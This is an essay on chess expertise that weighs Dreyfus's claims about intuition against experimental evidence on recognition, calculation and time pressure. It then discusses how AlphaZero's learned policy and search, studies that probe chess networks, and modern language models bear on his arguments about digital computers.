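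Kiesel, Kunde and colleagues (2009), in *Playing Chess Unconsciously*, tested whether players respond to boards they cannot consciously see. Participants again judged whether a king on a nine-square board was in check. Just before each board, another flashed for 20 milliseconds between patterns of random dots, too briefly for anyone to see. When asked afterwards whether these hidden boards showed a check, participants did no better than chance. Yet the twelve chess players responded 11 milliseconds faster when the hidden board called for the same answer as the visible one. This effect also appeared with hidden boards that they never saw openly, so they had not simply learned to connect those pictures with a response key. The 24 novices showed no such effect.

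To recognise a check, a player has to combine what a piece is with where it stands. Kiesel and colleagues therefore tested whether chess players are generally good at combining the two unconsciously. They removed the king and gave twelve new players an artificial rule: press one key for a rook on a white square or a knight on a black one, and the other key for the reverse. The effect vanished. The earlier players had evidently relied on stored pictures of checks, as one would expect from Simon's theory.

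The effect was small, 11 milliseconds in responses that took about half a second, and most of the "experts" were only intermediate club players. Even so, the result weakens Dreyfus's argument that the player who noticed an undefended rook could not plausibly have examined the pieces without knowing it. If an ordinary club player can register a check that he cannot consciously see, a master may well register an undefended piece in the same way, without counting through thousands of alternatives. But fringe consciousness, as Dreyfus described it, involves a dim awareness of the rest of the board, and these players were not aware of the hidden boards at all.

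### From zeroing in to "does not even think"

In 1965 Dreyfus argued that a chess player needs both to zero in and then to count out. He went considerably further in *Mind over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart. The brothers described five stages of skill, which Stuart Dreyfus (2004) summarised in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*. A novice follows rules, such as exchanging pieces whenever he gains material. An advanced beginner learns to recognise things that have no exact definition, like a weakened king's side. A competent player chooses a plan and takes responsibility for it. A proficient player sees at once what he should be aiming for but has to calculate how to get there. An expert also sees how to get there, and normally he "does not even think", calculate or solve problems.

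The chess player Dreyfus described in 1965 corresponds to the proficient player in the Dreyfus brothers' later account of skill, one stage below the top. The brothers classed masters as proficient and reserved the top stage for grandmasters, who feel a compelling sense of the best move.

They supported this with a demonstration. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He "more than held his own" over a series of games against a slightly weaker, but still master-level, player. Stuart Dreyfus compared him to a politician in a receiving line, who could easily do sums while greeting thousands of familiar faces.

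The demonstration shows that a very strong player can produce good moves while most of his conscious attention is elsewhere. It can't show how much the adding weakened his play, because the brothers reported no games in which the same two men played at the same speed without the adding. Kaplan was the stronger player, so he could have lost some of his strength and still done better than his opponent. His opponent also had only five seconds a move, which left little time to calculate. The comparison with recognising a familiar face doesn't favour the brothers' theory over Simon's, because Simon attributed chess intuition to just that kind of ability.

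Gobet and Chassy make similar complaints and cite a controlled study from 1995. Robbins and colleagues had players choose moves while doing a second task that occupied the part of working memory that directs attention, and the moves were noticeably worse. Because the positions were tactical, a defender of the Dreyfus brothers could answer that Kaplan won by intuitive strategy instead. Gobet and Chassy think this unlikely, since nearly every game between masters reaches a point where exact calculation decides it.

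### How much strength survives without time

If experts mainly see the right move, taking away their thinking time should do little harm to their play. The results of tests of this prediction depend a good deal on what researchers measure.

Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, compared players' ratings with their results in blitz tournaments, where each player had five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings. This strong correlation shows only that higher-rated players also tend to win at blitz. The players' ranking could stay the same even if everyone played much worse. A strong player may also keep an advantage in blitz by calculating faster than a weak one, which has little to do with intuition.

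Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that Kasparov performed at a rating of 2646 when he had to hurry against four to eight strong players at once, compared with his usual 2750. They called the drop slight. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, disagreed, because by then a drop of that size would have taken the world's best player to about 60th place. Under the rating formula, a player rated 2750 would score about 65% against one rated 2646. That is a real loss, but 2646 is still a strong grandmaster's rating.

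In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer program to find blunders in games that the same grandmasters played at different speeds. The grandmasters made 5.02 serious blunders per thousand moves when they had about three minutes a move, and 6.85 when they had less than thirty seconds. Chabris and Hearst called the increase substantial, but Gobet replied that it was only 36.5% after a more than sixfold cut in time, and that players who depended mainly on search should have suffered more. He also noted that the program caught only gross mistakes, while top players more often lose by accumulating small ones. That criticism weakens his own reading too, because small mistakes might have increased much more than blunders did.

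Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, measured the small mistakes in 104 pairs of games in which the same grandmasters met at about three minutes a move and again at about seven and a half seconds. They scored every move by how far it fell short of the computer's choice. The average loss per move rose from 0.20 pawns in the slow games to 0.38 in the fast ones, and 18 of the 20 players got worse. Vidulich and Tsang conclude that intuition can't be the main basis of expertise. Their figures show convincingly that calculation matters even at the top, but also that grandmasters keep much of their skill without it. With one twenty-fourth of the time, they still played a move that the program couldn't improve on 73% of the time, compared with 80% in the slow games.

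Other recent work also suggests that people play better chess when they have more time. Burns's 2025 thesis compared 200 "bullet" games, which leave players little more than a second a move, with 200 games from a slower championship, and found higher accuracy in the slower games. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, a paper from November 2026, describes programs that imitate human moves. When the humans were critically short of time, a program that ignored the clock played better than they did by about 0.15 pawns a move, while one that took the clock into account almost matched them.

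Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves from professional games and found that the longer a player thought, the less likely he was to find the best move. In slow games, each extra minute was associated with a drop of about two percentage points in that likelihood. This need not contradict the points above, because players think longer about positions they find difficult. Sunde and colleagues suggest this as the explanation. On their account, the quick moves were good because the player already saw what to do, and the result does not imply that he should have hurried the others.

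Vidulich and Tsang describe an experiment in which Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes to find the best move while thinking aloud, in both easy and difficult positions. In easy positions, the stronger players chose the first move they had mentioned 73% of the time. In difficult ones they did so only 22% of the time, and on the whole their final choices were better than their first ideas.

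### Whether the brothers denied search

Gobet wrote in 2018 that the Dreyfus brothers had ignored the evidence from de Groot onwards and claimed that experts "do not carry out search". Stuart Dreyfus and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2018) called this a caricature in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*. They pointed to a section of *Mind over Machine* on "deliberative rationality", which describes what experts do when they are unsure. The book's best-known sentence, that experts don't solve problems or make decisions, begins with "When things are proceeding normally". Stuart had also discussed de Groot with approval in 1982, including the remark that a master "immediately knows" in which direction to search.

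The brothers are right that they did not deny search, and Gobet was careless on this point. But the same 1982 paper argues that because strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move, their calculations "are not crucial to performance". The time-pressure studies count against this, because they show that calculation makes a clear difference to how well a grandmaster plays, even if it may not be crucial for playing like an expert. The exception for unusual situations also covers a lot of chess, since difficult positions are a normal part of serious games.

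Montero and Evans had criticized the brothers' view on different grounds in 2011. Dreyfus accepted that chess players deliberate, but he thought their deliberation rested on a kind of seeing that involved no reasons. Montero and Evans replied that even an intuitive move is rational, because the player can justify it. In *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2011), Gobet argued that both views were too extreme and that expertise combines intuition with deliberate search. His account is more convincing than either. Players may explain a move afterwards with reasons that didn't lead them to choose it. They may also rely on reasons they learned years ago without consciously reasoning about the move.

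Dreyfus was therefore closer to the truth in 1965 than in 1986. Strong players find the important part of a position very quickly, then gain a good deal by counting out moves. Things they are not looking at, or are trying to ignore, help determine what they notice. The experiments give little support to his further idea that strong players perceive the position as a whole that cannot be broken down into familiar parts. None of these experiments was designed to test whether a master concentrating on one corner of the board also remains dimly conscious of the rest, as James and Polanyi would say.

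## What AlphaZero's learned judgement does to the argument

Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that a chess program needs some counterpart to the master's way of seeing the board. Deep Blue had only a handwritten formula and enormous speed. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, has a much better counterpart, a judgement it learned by playing against itself.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero relies on a neural network, a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the network takes in the whole position at once, as a stack of grids that mark where each kind of piece stands. The network then outputs a policy, which gives every legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the result of the game from −1 for a certain loss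 to 1 for a certain win.

These outputs steer a tree search. The program makes many passes through the tree, each starting from the current position. At every position on the way down, it follows the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the program has reached through the move, and P is the probability the policy gives that move. N is the number of times the program has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move there, and the constant c sets how much the policy matters. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often.

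Suppose three moves have policy probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and all lead to equally good positions. On each pass, the program tries the move with the largest P ÷ (1 + n). This keeps the visits roughly proportional to the probabilities, so after 100 passes the moves have had about 70, 20 and 10 visits. If the third move then proves 0.2 better than the others on the value scale, and c is 1, roughly the next 300 passes all go to that move.

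This largely answers Dreyfus's objection that any heuristic discards some combinations a person could consider, because AlphaZero's policy doesn't discard any. The program may put off examining an improbable queen sacrifice, but the move's score rises while the program searches other moves, and the program will examine it if there is enough time.

### How it learns

At first the network's numbers are random, and so is its play. After each game against itself, a training procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce an error with two main parts. One is (z − v)², where v is the value the network gave a position and z is how the game ended. If the network gave 0.6 and the player lost, this comes to (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, compared with 0.36 for a draw. The other part is smallest when the policy matches the share of visits the search gave each move. A move that started with a probability of 0.1 and ended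 with most of the visits will therefore get a higher probability in similar positions later. The network gradually learns to favour, before any search, moves that the program once had to find by counting out.

After four hours of this, on thousands of specialised processors, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the champion program of 2016. In a match of 100 games at a minute a move, it won 28 and drew 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. Critics thought the conditions unfair to Stockfish, which had little memory and could not save time for difficult moves. In 2018 DeepMind published a 1,000-game match played under more normal conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

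Selective search doesn't always beat fast search. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions but kept the program's fast search, and Stockfish went on to win most of the major computer championships.

### Whether the policy zeroes in

Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach" and credit the idea to Shannon. They don't mention Dreyfus. *Pattern Recognition and Selective Search*, which compares AlphaZero with human experts, also finds that both rely mainly on recognising patterns and searching selectively. In Dreyfus's terms, the policy could be said to zero in and the search to count out. He and his brother would probably have welcomed the comparison, since long before AlphaZero they wrote that their model of skill had "cried out for connectionist implementation", meaning implementation in neural networks.

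AlphaZero's policy loosely resembles Dreyfus's zeroing in. But the policy rates moves, whereas Dreyfus's player is drawn to an area of the board before he has a move in mind. AlphaZero also runs its network at every new position in the tree, so it doesn't zero in once and then count out alternatives. This is closer to Gobet's account, in which a master alternates between recognition and search. At a minute a move, AlphaZero examines nearly five million positions. Dreyfus thought MacHack's 26,000 were far too many to resemble human play, and by that standard AlphaZero is much less like a person than MacHack was.

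AlphaZero undermines Dreyfus's conclusion about machines more than his description of players. It runs on digital computers, and it learned both chess and go, which he had named as examples of tasks that digital computers could handle only to a small extent. The go champion Lee Sedol also underrated computers before he lost 4–1 to AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, in March 2016. The day before the match, he said that "human intuition is still too advanced for A.I. to have caught up", according to Somers (2018), in *How the Artificial Intelligence Program AlphaZero Mastered Its Games*.

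The philosopher Bernard Williams found the weak point in the argument in 1973, when he reviewed *What Computers Can't Do* in The New York Review of Books. He noticed that "zeroing in" could mean either the ability to arrange a problem so that one can solve it economically or the experience of a problem organising itself around a promising approach. Anyone who solves hard problems needs the ability, but Dreyfus had not shown that a machine couldn't have it. Nor had he shown that a machine needed the experience, which might well be beyond it. AlphaZero illustrates Williams's distinction, because we can explain its moves completely without supposing that the board looks like anything to it.

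### Bodies, needs and experience

A defender of Dreyfus can still object that AlphaZero has no body and doesn't care whether it wins. The Dreyfus brothers held a similar view by 1988. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they argued that a network can extend what it has learned to new cases in many ways, and that people share a sense of which ways are reasonable. They thought a network would have to share "our needs, desires, and emotions and have a humanlike body" to acquire that sense from its own experience. Michael Sharkey thinks Dreyfus was still too receptive to neural networks because he paid too little attention to consciousness.

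Very little of this belonged to the argument of 1965. Dreyfus began that paper by setting aside whether robots could fall in love or be conscious. He asked how far a digital computer could exhibit simple intelligent behaviour, and his first example was playing games. In a footnote he mentions the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that intelligence depends on having a body, but says he will not defend it in the paper. He discusses needs only in connection with badly defined problems, where a vague dissatisfaction helps a person discover what the problem is. This doesn't apply to chess, because the player already knows that the goal is checkmate.

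Dreyfus's argument holds up better as a point about experience. In the chess passage, he asked what kind of program could turn unconscious counting into the awareness of interesting areas that players have. AlphaZero doesn't answer that question, but its success shows that a program can play superbly without anyone having answered it.

Stuart Dreyfus's *System 0* (2014) also gives the objection little support in the case of chess. He thinks emotion is essential for learning a skill because it provides the reward signal, but "plays no role" when someone exercises the skill. AlphaZero gets its reward signal from the rules, which determine who won. On his account, a program that has finished training isn't missing anything that an expert uses at the board.

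### Whether small steps can make a global judgement

Dreyfus thought that players take account of the whole board at once, and that a computer can't, because it works in discrete steps. This follows only if a process made of discrete steps must also consider the board one part at a time when we describe it in terms of chess.

Dreyfus came close to seeing the problem himself. In the 1965 paper he imagined a solution of ions, or charged particles, that reproduced the Müller-Lyer illusion as it settled into equilibrium. He argued that a digital computer could in principle solve the equations for this step by step, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that the ions themselves went through those steps. He was right, and by the same reasoning we can't conclude that a computer inspects a chess position piece by piece just because it does its arithmetic in steps.

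AlphaZero's hardware only multiplies, adds and applies other simple operations, but its network's output can depend on the whole board. Each layer calculates new numbers for a square from the previous layer's numbers for that square and its neighbours, so information can travel one square per layer. After seven layers, the numbers for one corner can depend on a piece in the opposite corner, and the network has many more layers than that. Moving one pawn can therefore change the probability the network assigns to every move, and no programmer had to write a rule for checking whether a rook has a defender.

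Dreyfus objected that a simulated brain would be processing information about chemistry, not about a rook. That objection doesn't apply to AlphaZero either, because its input is the position of the pieces on the board.

Williams had said he saw no reason in principle why a digital machine couldn't model even an analogue system. The philosopher John Haugeland replied in a 1974 letter to The New York Review of Books. He suggested that the brain might have no separate components with definite functions, only parts and processes that blend into one another, and that a digital computer might be unable to simulate such a system even in principle. He may be right about the brain, but blended functions alone don't rule out digital simulation, because a trained network has them too. Most of its nodes have no function that anyone can easily state, and it runs on an ordinary digital machine.

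By 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart were contrasting programs that manipulate symbols with networks that learn, rather than digital computers with some other kind of machine. They knew that researchers could simulate such networks on a digital computer. They now objected to the assumption that intelligent behaviour in a domain requires a theory of that domain, with a fixed set of features and rules relating them. Stuart Dreyfus later described a network as a "holistic mapping" from a situation to a response, citing a 1994 backgammon program that learned from self-play to match the world's best players. He also admitted that the brothers' 1986 book had explained expertise much as Simon did, except for insisting that the expert recognises the most similar remembered situation as a whole. They changed the explanation when they learned what networks could do.

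AlphaZero fits this later position very well, but Dreyfus's position in 1965 was different. In the earlier paper he quoted with approval Shannon's hope for a computer that would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" and whose individual components would have no easily described function. He concluded that progress would have to wait for different hardware, but Shannon's description turned out to fit software that runs on the old kind.

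### What the network has learned

The brothers accepted that one could always describe a trained network as detecting features, even if they were "highly abstract" features that nobody has a name for. They doubted that such features captured the real structure of a domain, because further training could change what a node detected.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested something close to this. They tried to recover human chess concepts from the activity inside AlphaZero's network using a weighted sum. The concepts ranged from simple ones like a passed pawn to general ones like king safety. The method worked for many of them, often better than it did on the raw position, so the network must have computed relevant information. Early in training, the network's value output depended mainly on material, and king safety and mobility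 became important only later. The concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run.

AlphaZero learned much of what people know about chess without seeing a human game. The similarity between the two training runs poses a difficulty for the Dreyfus brothers, since it suggests that some of what a network learns reflects the game itself rather than chance differences in training. But the recovered concepts were incomplete, and McGrath and colleagues stress that their method finds correlations. It can't show, for example, that the network uses king safety to choose a move.

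Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, later extracted ideas from the network that were unfamiliar to people and showed example positions to four grandmasters. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. With four players and no control group, the evidence is modest, but it suggests that people can learn some of the network's judgement from well-chosen examples, without anyone stating a rule. Dreyfus thought people acquire most of their skills this way.

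### Judgement that contains looking ahead

AlphaGo's policy network could choose moves without search, but Quanta Magazine reported in 2016 that AlphaGo needed more than this to get beyond amateur level. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the approach much further in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They used Stockfish to evaluate the available moves in positions from ten million games, and trained a network to predict those evaluations. The network played online blitz by choosing the move with the best predicted evaluation, and reached a rating of 2895 against humans.

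This strongly supports the idea that judgement alone can produce very strong chess. But the network still depended on counting indirectly, because it learned from the results of Stockfish's searches. It also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. When all its best moves looked certain to win, it could drift from one plan to another, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among those moves.

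In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) then studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They altered the network's internal activity at particular squares and observed how its choice of move changed. The changes often had an unusually large effect at squares where pieces would land later in the best line of play. In positions with one clearly best line, a simple probe could predict with 92% accuracy the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of moves up to seven ahead in some positions, and of more than one possible line.

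A network can therefore answer in a single pass, with no search program around it, and still compute part of a continuation. Some of its internal processing resembles counting, even though it looks like seeing from the outside.

It also suggests why a player might count unconsciously at first and then switch to counting consciously, which Dreyfus had thought made no sense. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can look only a limited number of moves ahead in one pass. To look further, a program has to work out the position after a few moves and run the network again, as AlphaZero's search does. Nobody knows whether human players work like this, but it makes sense for a slow process to use a fast one repeatedly when the fast one can't look far enough ahead.

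### Dreyfus's own list of harder tasks

Dreyfus could still argue that chess is a closed world. In a 1974 letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that only the colour and position of the pieces matter in checkers, not their size or temperature. Translating "The book is in the pen", however, requires knowing how big books and pens are. In a James Bond film, the book might even be in a fountain pen.

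This is partly right. AlphaZero's training depends on rules that generate every possible position and on a result that nobody can dispute. Few everyday problems have either, so its success at chess doesn't show that the same method would work elsewhere. But Dreyfus's claim was about digital computers in general, and his 1965 paper lists the tasks he expected them to fail at. These included nonformal tasks, such as translation in context and recognition of distorted patterns, for which he thought no program was possible. In a footnote he offered such activities as milestones and claimed that a machine that reached them "could not be" a digital computer.

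Digital computers can now do both of these. Websites used to ask visitors to read distorted letters to prove that they were human, but in 2014 Google reported that its software could read the hardest of them with 99.8% accuracy. Language models translate ordinary prose fluently and have no difficulty with the book and the pen. Dreyfus also put chess in the same class as proving theorems in areas of mathematics where no mechanical procedure can settle every question. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a program that writes computer-checked proofs, solved an open problem about factorials that the mathematician Paul Erdős had helped to pose. AI systems settled much more famous problems later that year.

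Martin and Williams offer a way to keep part of Dreyfus's view. They compare ChatGPT to Deep Blue's store of grandmaster games, since both draw on a record of intelligent human behaviour that nobody had to turn into rules. They see ChatGPT more as one component of an "extended-mind cyborg" than as an intelligent machine, because people write the texts it learns from and the prompts it answers. They also report that it was not very good at deductive logic, which was fair of early versions but is now badly out of date.

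Language models do owe their sense of what is relevant largely to human writing. This fits Dreyfus's belief that nobody would ever manage to write down human background understanding as a list of facts and rules. But he concluded that digital computers would therefore be unable to use it, and language models learned to use it from examples. Learned judgement does not always depend on a human record either, since AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess.
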